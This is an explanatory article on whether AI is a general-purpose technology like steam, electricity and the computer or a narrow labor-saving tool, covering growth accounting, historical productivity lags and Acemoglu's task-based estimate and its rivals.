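# Is AI a General-Purpose Technology or a Narrow Tool? Measurable Predictions That Would Tell Them Apart

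## The question and the measures used to answer it

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) belongs with them or is closer to an ordinary labor-saving invention, which raises output once and then stops adding to growth. The answer matters because one extra percentage point of annual growth, sustained for thirty years, leaves an economy about a third bigger than it would otherwise have been.

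### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) examines generative AI, which produces text, code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. The paper uses three older inventions to frame the choice between a general-purpose technology and a narrow tool, starting with the light bulb. Once cheap bulbs existed, workplaces adopted them gradually, and output per hour rose because people could see better and had fewer accidents. The gain was considerable because nearly all work needs light. When the market became saturated, the direct gain ended. Output per hour stayed at its higher level, but its growth fell back to the old pace. Such an invention is a narrow tool: it raises productivity in a limited set of tasks, and its effect on growth ends when adoption is complete. The light bulb counts as narrow because it did one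 job, even though it was used nearly everywhere.

The electric dynamo, which turns motion into current, had wider consequences than the light bulb. Factories had driven their machines with belts running from a single power source, such as a steam engine. Wires carried power more efficiently, and that gain alone would have resembled the light bulb's. But wires also let owners arrange production more freely, and firms later built less centralized factories. The new layout was itself an innovation, and it raised productivity again.

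The compound microscope is an example of what economists call inventions in the method of invention: technologies that make research itself cheaper or more productive. Growth can stay higher for as long as such a technology makes new ideas come faster. A technology can be both an invention of this kind and general-purpose. Baily and colleagues placed generative AI in both categories, citing "substantial evidence". In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), they instead cited "suggestive evidence" and concluded that plausible outcomes range widely in size and timing.

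### The three criteria

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992) set out the criteria that economists still use: pervasiveness, an inherent potential for technical improvement, and innovational complementarities.

Pervasiveness means that many industries use the technology as an input. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared information technology with electricity, say a general-purpose technology should spread to most sectors of the economy. Pervasiveness matters because a gain in one small industry barely changes the national figures. But it doesn't distinguish a general-purpose technology like the dynamo from a narrow tool like the light bulb, since both spread almost everywhere.

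Innovational complementarities exist when progress in the core technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. Baily and colleagues call the result knock-on innovation. For example, office software, cash machines and internet routers followed the computer, and reliable electricity led to the electric arc furnace, which turns scrap steel into usable metal. Some knock-on innovations are ways of organizing people. The joint-stock company followed the three-masted sailing ship because the owners of large trading fleets needed to finance their voyages.

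Technical improvement matters because it raises the point at which a market saturates. As chipmakers put more transistors on each chip, the price of computing fell until it was profitable to put electronics even in inexpensive toys. A market that had looked saturated grew again when the price fell.

### Levels and growth rates

An invented example shows why knock-on innovation matters so much. Suppose output per hour starts at 100 and would grow 1.5% a year without any new technology. A narrow tool then raises output per hour by 5% in total as it spreads over ten years. This adds about half a percentage point a year, so growth is about 2.0% during that decade. From the eleventh year, growth returns to 1.5%, and output per hour stays 5% higher than it would have been without the tool.

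Now suppose a general-purpose technology has the same first use, worth 5% over ten years, but prompts another use of the same size every five years. Baily and colleagues describe the effect of such a technology as a series of overlapping light bulbs. Once the second use begins, two uses are always spreading at once, and growth stays near 2.5% as long as new uses keep coming.

| | No new technology | Narrow tool | General-purpose technology |
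|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, years 1–5 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Growth per year, years 6–10 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth per year, years 11–30 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Output per hour in year 10 | 116 | 122 | 125 |
| Output per hour in year 30 | 156 | 164 | 204 |

The narrow tool and the general-purpose technology produce exactly the same figures for the first five years. They differ by half a point in years six to ten, and the gap becomes obvious only after that.

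Higher growth from a general-purpose technology need not be permanent, because people can run out of new uses for it. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), output per hour in the US business sector grew 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, during the computer and internet boom, and 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022.

The recent trend in productivity growth already includes gains from earlier information technology, such as machine learning, the pattern-finding methods that came before generative AI. Baily and colleagues warn that those gains may be fading. If they are, generative AI has to replace them before it can raise growth above its recent average, so growth could stay at that average even if the technology is useful.

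### Taking growth apart

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's agency for employment and productivity data, publishes it every quarter, and by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) it rose by that amount over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The number carries no information about the cause. An hour of work can yield more because the worker has better equipment, because the worker is more skilled, or because the firm has found a better method. Economists separate these causes with growth accounting:

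output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labor share × labor growth) + TFP growth

The shares are each input's part of total costs. If capital makes up 38% of costs, economists estimate that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.38%. This inference is most reliable in competitive markets. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in measured labor and capital does not explain. Statisticians cannot observe it directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the contributions of labor and capital from output growth.

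The figures for 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) show how this works. In US private businesses outside farming, output grew 2.6%, capital input 2.7% and labor input 1.1%. The bureau's total for the two inputs combined implies a capital share of about 0.38, which leaves 0.62 for labor:

(0.38 × 2.7) + (0.62 × 1.1) = 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7

2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9

The bureau works from unrounded numbers, and its own figure for TFP growth is 0.8%.

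The same data explain labor productivity once hours come off both sides. Hours worked grew 0.4% in 2025, so output per hour grew 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2%. The rest of the growth in labor input was an improvement in what the bureau calls labor composition and others call labor quality. The bureau estimates it from shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce, and it grew 0.6%. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer from the research organization RAND, gives the formula:

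labor productivity growth = capital share × (capital growth − hours growth) + labor share × labor quality growth + TFP growth

For 2025 this comes to 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.1, a tenth short of 2.2 because of rounding.

The first term, worth 0.9 points, is capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour worked. Spending on AI data centers shows up here. If the new machines produce nothing useful, statisticians still count their cost share as a contribution from capital, and TFP comes out lower by the same amount. Rising capital deepening is therefore evidence that firms are buying equipment, and output data are needed to tell whether the equipment pays off.

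TFP growth is closer to what people mean by technological progress, since it rises only when firms get more from the same inputs. But the bureau lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between firms among its sources, alongside technological change. Errors in measuring output or inputs also affect it. For example, much of what firms spend on reorganizing around a new technology goes uncounted, which can depress measured TFP just when that technology is spreading.

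The business cycle also distorts TFP. When demand is strong, firms run their machines for longer and people work harder in each hour. Output rises but measured inputs do not, so TFP goes up without any advance in technology. Utilization-adjusted TFP removes an estimate of this effect. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page, updated in August 2026, shows that TFP in the US business sector grew 1.1% over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026. Utilization rose by about 1.5%, so utilization-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%.

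TFP growth is erratic even over a full year. In the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series on FRED, a data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, TFP grew 3.9% in 2021, fell 1.1% in 2022 and grew 1.6% in 2023. Much of this movement came from the pandemic and the recovery from it, not from changes in technology. Early estimates also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) raised its figure for 2024 TFP growth in private business from 1.3% to 1.5%. Its estimate for the latest year always uses six broad types of capital, while its estimates for older years use ninety. In the invented example above, the narrow tool and the general-purpose technology differ by between half a point and one point a year. Swings and revisions of this size can hide such a gap for several years.

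### Evidence that separates the hypotheses

A discriminating prediction is an observable outcome that is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Many facts about AI, including some of the most quoted evidence, fit both hypotheses. Rapid early adoption fits both because a good narrow tool also spreads fast. Flat total factor productivity in the early years fits both because a narrow tool may be too small to show in national statistics, and a general-purpose technology may need years of reorganization before it shows there.

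Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster demonstrated the second problem in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). Their statistical model estimates the probability that the US economy is in a period of sustained high productivity growth. They ran it on data that stopped in 1997, when the computer boom had already begun. The probabilities were rising, more so for labor productivity than for TFP, but they fell well short of certainty. Because they used revised data, the picture was even less clear to people at the time. Someone who dismissed the computer in 1997 because TFP looked weak would have been wrong, but TFP would have looked just as weak for a technology that went on to disappoint.

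Sytsma's reading of recent data has a similar problem. He found that capital deepening contributed about 0.9 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth from 2023 to mid-2025, up from roughly 0.3 in the 2010s, while TFP improved only modestly. He considers this pattern typical of general-purpose technologies, for which investment comes early and efficiency gains later. But an expensive narrow tool or a mistaken investment boom would produce the same pattern, so it is only weak evidence for the general-purpose view.

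Another of Sytsma's remarks is more useful as a test, because the two hypotheses predict different outcomes that statisticians can measure. If AI turns out to be specific to certain domains, he argues, its gains should stay in particular sectors, whereas electricity and information technology brought a delayed acceleration across the economy.

The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an outcome discriminates. It is the probability of the outcome under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that clear productivity gains in most industries by 2030 have a 60% chance if AI is a general-purpose technology and a 15% chance if it is a narrow tool:

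0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4

Seeing those gains would multiply the odds in favor of the general-purpose technology by four. A person who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and a skeptic who began at 1 to 4 would move to even odds. Not seeing the gains would shift the odds the other way, though less strongly, by a factor of 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.47. That would turn even odds into roughly 2 to 1 for the narrow tool. If flat TFP in the early years has a 70% chance under the general-purpose hypothesis and an 80% chance under the narrow one, the ratio is about 0.9, so observing flat TFP would barely change anyone's odds.

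People will disagree about these probabilities, and they have to commit to them before the data arrive. Otherwise a believer in the general-purpose view can attribute every disappointing year to a long lag, and a prediction with no date can't be shown wrong. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent, but labor productivity and TFP both depend on the same estimate of output. If a revision to that estimate raises both, the two increases count as one piece of evidence.

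## The case that AI follows electricity and the computer

Economists who class AI with electricity and the computer expect industries to keep finding new uses for it and much of the gain to come long after the technology arrives. They base the first expectation on a model of how the makers and users of a technology respond to each other, and the second on the history of steam, electricity and computers.

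### How makers and users spur each other on

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out the model in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, published in a journal in 1995. One industry makes the core technology, and many others build it into their own products and methods. When chips improve, for example, carmakers and banks earn more from research that relies on chips, so they do more of it. Their new products enlarge the market for chips, which gives chipmakers a reason to improve chips again.

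Here z is the quality of the core technology, T is the level of a user industry's own technology, and V(z, T) is what the industry gains from the two together. The central assumption is that an increase in T adds more to V when z is higher. A user industry therefore raises T when it expects a higher z, and the maker of the core technology raises z when it expects user industries to raise T.

The same dependence leads both sides to invest too little. Suppose a chipmaker could develop a better chip for $70 million. Ten industries could each spend $12 million redesigning their products around it, and each redesign would then be worth $20 million. The whole project costs $190 million and yields $200 million, so it is worth doing. But the price of the chip divides the gain between maker and users, and each side looks only at its own part:

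chipmaker's profit = (its share × 200) − 70

each industry's profit = (the remaining share × 20) − 12

The chipmaker loses money if it keeps less than 35% of the gain, and the industries lose money if the chipmaker keeps more than 40%. At any price that puts the chipmaker's share outside that range, one side refuses and a worthwhile project doesn't happen.

Users also depend on one another. If the chipmaker keeps 37.5% of the gain, it earns $75 million, a $5 million profit. If one industry dropped out, the chipmaker would earn only $67.5 million and cancel the chip, so the other nine industries would lose their gains too. The industry that leaves considers only its own loss of $500,000, and it has no way to charge the others for helping to support the chip.

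Expectations also matter, because if industries doubt that the chip will appear, they won't redesign anything, and the chipmaker then has no reason to develop it. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, point out that such a game can produce vicious circles as well as virtuous ones. A technology with great potential can therefore go underused for years.

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, builds the delay into a model of growth. In the model, each new general-purpose technology prompts firms to invest in equipment and methods that work with it. The technology raises output and productivity only once enough of these exist, and until then both grow slowly or even fall.

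### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam supplied only as much power in Britain as water did. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives 160,000 horsepower for each that year. By 1870 steam supplied about 2.1 million horsepower and water 230,000, but mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of the steam power, and farming and most services hardly used any.

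Steam spread slowly because the early engines were expensive to run. For a given amount of power, the engines that preceded Watt's needed 30 pounds of coal, Watt's needed 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5. By the early twentieth century, the figure was 2. High-pressure engines made economic sense in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. In a typical Lancashire mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 in 1870.

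Crafts used growth accounting to estimate what steam added to British labor productivity. The contribution of steam capital is its share of national income multiplied by the growth of steam power per worker. From 1800 to 1830 steam power per worker grew 3.9% a year, but steam engines earned only 0.4% of national income:

0.004 × 3.9 = 0.016, or about 0.02 percentage points a year

For the efficiency gain, Crafts asked how much more a later year's steam power would have cost at an earlier year's price. In 1910 Britain used 9.659 million steam horsepower. In constant prices, each had cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and cost £4.0 in 1910:

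(7.9 − 4.0) × 9.659 million = £37.7 million

That saving equalled 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, it added about 0.05 points a year to growth.

Steam engines and railways together added 0.01 points a year before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850, 0.38 from 1850 to 1870, and 0.21 from 1870 to 1910. Railways, a later use of steam, supplied 0.26 of the 0.38 points at the peak, more than twice as much as steam engines, which fits the general-purpose view well. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

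These figures leave out any inventions that steam prompted in other industries. Crafts reports that historians find few before 1850, because textile makers had first developed all their major advances for other kinds of power. The figures probably leave out more after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, used less fuel and ran more steadily, and it helped manufacturers concentrate production in larger centers.

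Even so, a technology widely considered general-purpose added less than 0.4 points a year at its peak, counting only the effects Crafts could measure. A contribution that small from AI could easily be lost in the yearly swings of US TFP.

### Electricity and the factory floor

Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to the History News Network. Yet the economic historian Paul David estimated that around 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats these figures from David's 1990 article. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David drew the parallel between electricity and computers for economists who were puzzled that computers had raised measured productivity so little.

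Owners of steam-powered factories had built them on several floors around a single engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. The first electric factories kept much of this arrangement. Each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines, a system called group drive. Many firms did not give each machine its own motor, a system called unit drive, until the 1920s. They could then build on a single story and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. Walls no longer had to hold up heavy overhead shafts, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

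*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why this took forty years. Manufacturers had serviceable plants designed around shafts, and it did not pay to scrap them. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17, when large central stations began to serve whole regions. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

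Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital, grew by less than 1% a year in US manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright checked whether a few industries had produced the jump. They used a distinction from the economist Arnold Harberger, who compared growth from a common cause to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and growth from scattered local causes to mushrooms. The 1920s seemed to fit the yeast pattern, because productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. Sytsma looks for the same kind of breadth in the case of AI. Growth was slower outside manufacturing. Over the decade, TFP rose 76% in manufacturing, 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% on farms.

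David and Wright credit changes in the labor market as well as electricity. The First World War and the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe. Relative to other prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried to keep their workers, many of whom had recently finished high school and could learn one new routine after another.

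By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones, which allows a rough comparison. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, but it stayed far below the American rate of the 1920s. Britain had also lost export markets and let its apprenticeships decline without putting much in their place. Two countries that used the same technology to about the same extent got very different results, so the share of firms that adopt AI will be a poor guide to how much they gain from it.

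### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Engineers had invented the transistor and worked out the basic design of computers by the end of the 1940s, and the cost of computing had been falling ever since. Baily and colleagues note that productivity surged some fifty years after costs began to fall.

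Computers were still a small part of the economy when Solow spoke. David and Wright report that computer equipment supplied 0.56% of the services that American firms got from their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By their estimate, computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electric power had through American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century.

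The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel measured the contribution of computers, software and telecommunications equipment to US labor productivity. Crafts combined their estimates, in percentage points a year:

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labor productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Part due to more computing equipment per hour | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Part due to efficiency gains in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
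| Part due to other TFP growth | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Computing accounted for half of productivity growth, 0.68 percentage points out of 1.36, in the years when Solow could not find its effect in the statistics. That was well above steam's contribution at its peak. US statisticians count a faster machine as more computing, which Crafts estimates adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's figure, but computing would still come out ahead without it. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) also finds that computing's contribution looks relatively large before 1995, so part of the puzzle was that people had expected too much too soon.

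Those who hold the general-purpose view expect computers to make the industries that use them more inventive, which should raise TFP outside the computer industry. But the table shows that other TFP growth, which here includes improvements in workforce skills, was lower in 1996–2001 than in 1991–95. The using industries gained mainly by buying more equipment. Crafts mentions firm-level studies suggesting that computers brought larger indirect gains, but nobody had convincingly measured these for the economy as a whole.

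The boom was also short. After 2004, output per hour in the business sector grew less than half as fast as it had during the boom, according to the San Francisco Fed. *Why isn't digitalisation improving productivity growth?* (2023) summarizes the economist Robert Gordon's argument that growth slowed because newer inventions such as smartphones and social media have far less economic value than electricity, indoor sanitation or modern transport.

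David and Wright think the electrical surge of the 1920s did much to launch an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The computer produced about nine years of strong growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electrification spread more widely, while information technology looked more revolutionary as a technology. They remained optimistic because computing was still spreading and its price was still falling, but growth over the next decade and a half was weaker than they had hoped. If AI follows the computer, we should therefore expect much less growth than if it follows electricity.

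### How long the gains took

| Technology and country | Starting date | Period of clear gains | Lag | TFP growth a year, before and during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769, Watt's patent | 1850–70 | About 80 years | 0.04 points from steam, then 0.20 |
| Electricity, US | 1881, early generating stations | 1919–29 | About 40 years | Under 1% in manufacturing, then over 5% |
| Computers, US | Late 1940s, first transistors | 1996–2001 | About 50 years | 0.27 points from making computing equipment, then 0.77 |

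The last column mixes different measures because historians have not made the same estimate for every technology. The figures for steam and computers show each technology's contribution to national TFP growth, while the figures for electricity cover all TFP growth in manufacturing, whatever its cause.

The lags depend heavily on the chosen start dates. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the age of electricity from 1894 and that of information technology from 1971, which shortens both lags to about 25 years. If AI's start date is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, clear gains would come in the late 2040s with a 25-year lag and in the early 2060s with a 40-year lag.

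AI may raise productivity sooner than electricity did, because it runs on computers and networks that most firms already own, whereas electrification had to wait for old factories to wear out. By the end of 2025, half of American workers had used AI at work, according to a Gallup poll that Baily and colleagues cite. Electric motors had spread far less in factories after twenty years. British industry also caught up with American electrification quickly, because it could adopt a mature technology without repeating every mistake. But electricity did little for productivity in 1900 partly because few factories used it. If AI does little in the late 2020s despite its faster adoption, its defenders will have to blame slow reorganization within firms that already use it.

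David and Wright warned against using the parallel to predict timing. In 1999 they thought the history of the dynamo made it reasonable to be patient with the computer, but they did not think it showed that a productivity surge had to come, or when. Their caution proved sensible, since the surge of the late 1990s was already under way and ended within about five years.

### Who applies the pattern to AI today

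Baily and colleagues make the most detailed case that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. Some of their best evidence is that the core technology keeps improving. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models, could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024 a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computing had fallen nearly sixtyfold in 17 years. Better methods also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. They also point to products that others have built on the models, such as coding assistants. In *Generative AI*, a short paper from May 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect "a sustained positive impact on productivity".

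Baily and colleagues add several reservations, the most important about reorganization. Bresnahan observed in 2024 that earlier forms of AI had spread mainly where firms needed little complementary invention, such as companies that had been digital from the start. Baily and colleagues expect such companies to lead again, and they consider how quickly other firms reorganize a key influence on the size and timing of the gains.

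They also worry about the money already committed to data centers and power generation. Firms cannot easily undo these investments, and similar ones have done substantial damage when the forecasts behind them proved wrong. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the makers of AI have not waited for users to move first, so if either side is investing too little, it is more likely the users.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reached a similar but more tentative view in its working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*. It found "considerable potential" for generative AI to qualify, based on early evidence of wide use, continued improvement and the further innovation it prompts. It expects the long-run gains to come especially from inventions that AI prompts in other fields, and to depend on government policy.

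In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a version of this view in which the effects arrive more slowly. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but were still subject to the ordinary limits on how people adopt new tools. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and spreading the products through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but organizations, laws and working habits change far more slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. Over the next few years, their forecast for TFP would be hard to distinguish from that of someone who thinks AI is a narrow tool.

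### Does economic history need the category?

Some historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful idea. The economic historian Alexander Field (2011) argued that the cotton gin did one job but arguably had large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly affected it. If generality and importance are so easily separated, Field argued, the label does not pick out the inventions that matter. Field also doubted that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to share a label.

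Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply with a longer list of requirements. Besides wide use, steady improvement and complementary inventions, they require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. This excludes the pen, which people could replace with other pens, and keeps electricity, without which computers and much else would not work. They see no reason why a technology outside the category, such as the cotton gin, shouldn't also have large effects. They accept that the category's boundary is fuzzy, but economists still find "monopoly" a useful word even though the boundary between a monopoly and a market with a few sellers is fuzzy too.

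Researchers also disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues include the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, which each have a single broad use, because they spread through most of the economy and led to many further inventions. Candidates in the literature range from the waterwheel to lasers and include the factory system. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", since history may not contain so many separate revolutions. They preferred to treat some candidates as parts of a larger one. For example, the moving assembly line spread alongside factory electrification.

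Calling AI a general-purpose technology means less if many technologies qualify. Bekar and colleagues define the term by a technology's technical features and deliberately exclude its effects on national productivity. Lasers meet their definition because hospitals, shops and astronomers all depend on them, even though lasers fitted easily into the existing economy and caused no great upheaval. Jovanovic and Rousseau, by contrast, require a technology to have a long-lasting effect on the whole economy.

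People who argue about AI often switch between the two definitions. Evidence that AI is widely used, improving and productive of new inventions supports the claim that it is a general-purpose technology in Bekar and colleagues' sense. Concluding that AI will speed up growth also requires evidence that its effect is large, which the history of steam and the laser does not guarantee. Bekar and colleagues also note that only the earlier models made a slump followed by a surge inevitable, and did so by design. Those models assumed, for instance, that everyone recognizes a new general-purpose technology when it arrives. Later models allow such a technology to sustain growth without a slump or a surge, so flat productivity is not a sign that a surge is coming.

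### A label that comes in hindsight

Steam, electricity and the computer are the textbook cases because they succeeded, so a list of lags drawn from them leaves out technologies that looked promising and then stalled. Bekar and colleagues give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right features but which engineers have not made efficient enough to spread widely. Vannuccini and Prytkova list other technologies that researchers have proposed as candidates, including carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. If a fair share of such candidates disappoint, a promising start should raise our confidence in AI less than the three famous cases suggest.

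Even technologies that become general-purpose can be hard to recognize early. Bekar and colleagues say the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no obvious moment of change in between. They also hold that historians can show that a technology is general-purpose but can almost never show that it isn't, because further research may turn up features that earlier work missed. This may be logically right, but it makes the claim that a technology is general-purpose hard to test.

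Electricity seemed to fail one patent-based test of a general-purpose technology. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) found that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than those citing chemical inventions. Bekar and colleagues answer that an inventor who patents a radio or a kitchen appliance doesn't cite electricity, because everyone takes it for granted. They add that many of the changes in factory design were never patented. Anyone who uses patents to judge AI faces the same problem, because inventors may mention AI less often as it becomes more ordinary.

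### AI as a large technical system

Vannuccini and Prytkova accept that AI is important but think economists have misclassified it. They argue that a general-purpose technology is a single technology that many industries adopt, while AI is a combination of algorithms, computing hardware and data, each with its own producers and pace of change. A carmaker working on self-driving cars wants chips that use less power, and a hospital wants data it may lawfully use. Improvements therefore come from many sources at once. They propose calling AI a "large technical system", a term scholars of technology use for infrastructure such as telephone networks.

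Electricity weakens the contrast between general-purpose technologies and large technical systems. Bekar and colleagues describe it as a cluster of inventions, including the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and the transmission line, none of which was the critical one. David and Wright show that factories could not profit from it until there were regional utilities and new forms of regulation. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of large technical systems from the growth of electric power networks. If electricity is the leading example of both, AI can be both too.

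Vannuccini and Prytkova also argued that AI was not pervasive, but their data are now old. They relied on 2019 job advertisements, in which AI made up at most 2.4% of postings in any industry, and on a survey covering 2017, in which fewer than 3% of American firms used or tested any one AI technique. By March 2026 about 17% of firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Baily and colleagues cite.

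Vannuccini and Prytkova's argument about substitutes has lasted better. They observed that AI mostly replaced older software in activities that were already heavily computerized, such as online retail and advertising, and that firms could have gone back to their earlier methods without much trouble. A defender of the comparison with electricity can answer that the electric motor was just as easy to replace in 1900, when most factories still ran on steam or water power, and that it became indispensable only after owners had rebuilt their plants around it. For the comparison to hold, firms will have to build products and ways of working that fail when the AI is switched off, rather than just keep using it to do existing tasks a little more cheaply.

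## The case that AI is a narrower tool with a one-time gain

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, calculated that total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by about two-thirds of one percent over ten years if firms keep using AI mainly to do existing tasks a little more cheaply. He released the calculation in 2024 and published it in a journal as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*.

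People who hold this view expect a moderate saving on a limited set of tasks, and no further gain after that. They can still think AI is useful and widely used, as the light bulb was.

### Acemoglu's formula

The formula multiplies two numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

For the share of tasks, Acemoglu started from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 of which tasks AI could speed up considerably. Weighted by their contribution to GDP, those tasks came to 19.9% of the economy. But a firm will use AI only where it pays. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and estimated that US firms would find it profitable in 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied that percentage to AI in general:

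0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046

AI would therefore affect just under 5% of the economy's tasks. To estimate the saving on each, he averaged two studies. In one, ChatGPT saved professionals 40% on writing tasks. In the other, customer-service staff became 14% more productive with an AI assistant. The average is 27%, but this is a saving on labor only. Tasks also need equipment, software and buildings, and labor accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the kind of work AI can affect:

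0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In an economy that produces around $30 trillion a year, this would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. But the yearly gain would be too small to distinguish from the yearly swings in national TFP statistics.

Acemoglu then lowered his TFP estimate to about 0.55%, because the early experiments had tested easy tasks. He expects AI to save less on tasks where success is harder to judge, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, than on tasks like writing a press release. He estimates a larger gain in GDP, 1% to 1.5%, because firms would also buy more equipment.

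### Why the two numbers can be multiplied

The economist Charles Hulten proved the theorem behind the formula in 1978. In an efficient, competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises TFP by this amount:

change in TFP = (spending on the activity ÷ GDP) × percentage fall in its cost

Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and spends $5 of it on customer service. AI cuts that cost by 20%, which frees $1 worth of workers and equipment. Competitive markets pay workers and equipment roughly what they add to output, so the freed ones add about $1 of output when they move to other work. Total output rises by about 1% (5% × 20%). Which other industries depend on customer service doesn't affect the calculation, because their spending on it already reflects its value to them.

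The theorem is exact only for very small changes. When the cost of an activity falls a long way, spending on it changes too. As American farms became more productive, people did not eat proportionately more, so farming shrank to about 1% of the economy, and further improvements in farming now add little. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Computing's share of spending grew instead, because people bought so much more of it as its price fell.

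Three OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, applied Acemoglu's method to each industry separately in a 2026 paper for the American Economic Association conference session *AI and Productivity*. They found that the gains in finance, information technology and professional services could be up to thirty times those in farming and mining. The Baumol effect was small, provided that consumers respond to lower prices by buying proportionately more or that workers and capital can move freely between industries. They estimated a gain of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year for the whole economy. This is at least four times Acemoglu's estimate, so the inputs must explain most of the difference.

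### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This comes to 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The share of tasks that AI can affect is three times his, the share of those tasks worth automating is 2.2 times his, and the saving on labor is 1.5 times his. The labor share is almost the same. In proportional terms, the difference in the share of tasks AI can affect therefore accounts for nearly half of the gap, and the difference in the share worth automating accounts for about a third.

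The 60% exposure figure is the weakest of the three. It comes from a study that rated occupations by the abilities they require, not by their individual tasks. An occupation can rely heavily on abilities that AI has and still include plenty of work that AI cannot do. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that the study's percentage would be about the same if measured as a share of GDP.

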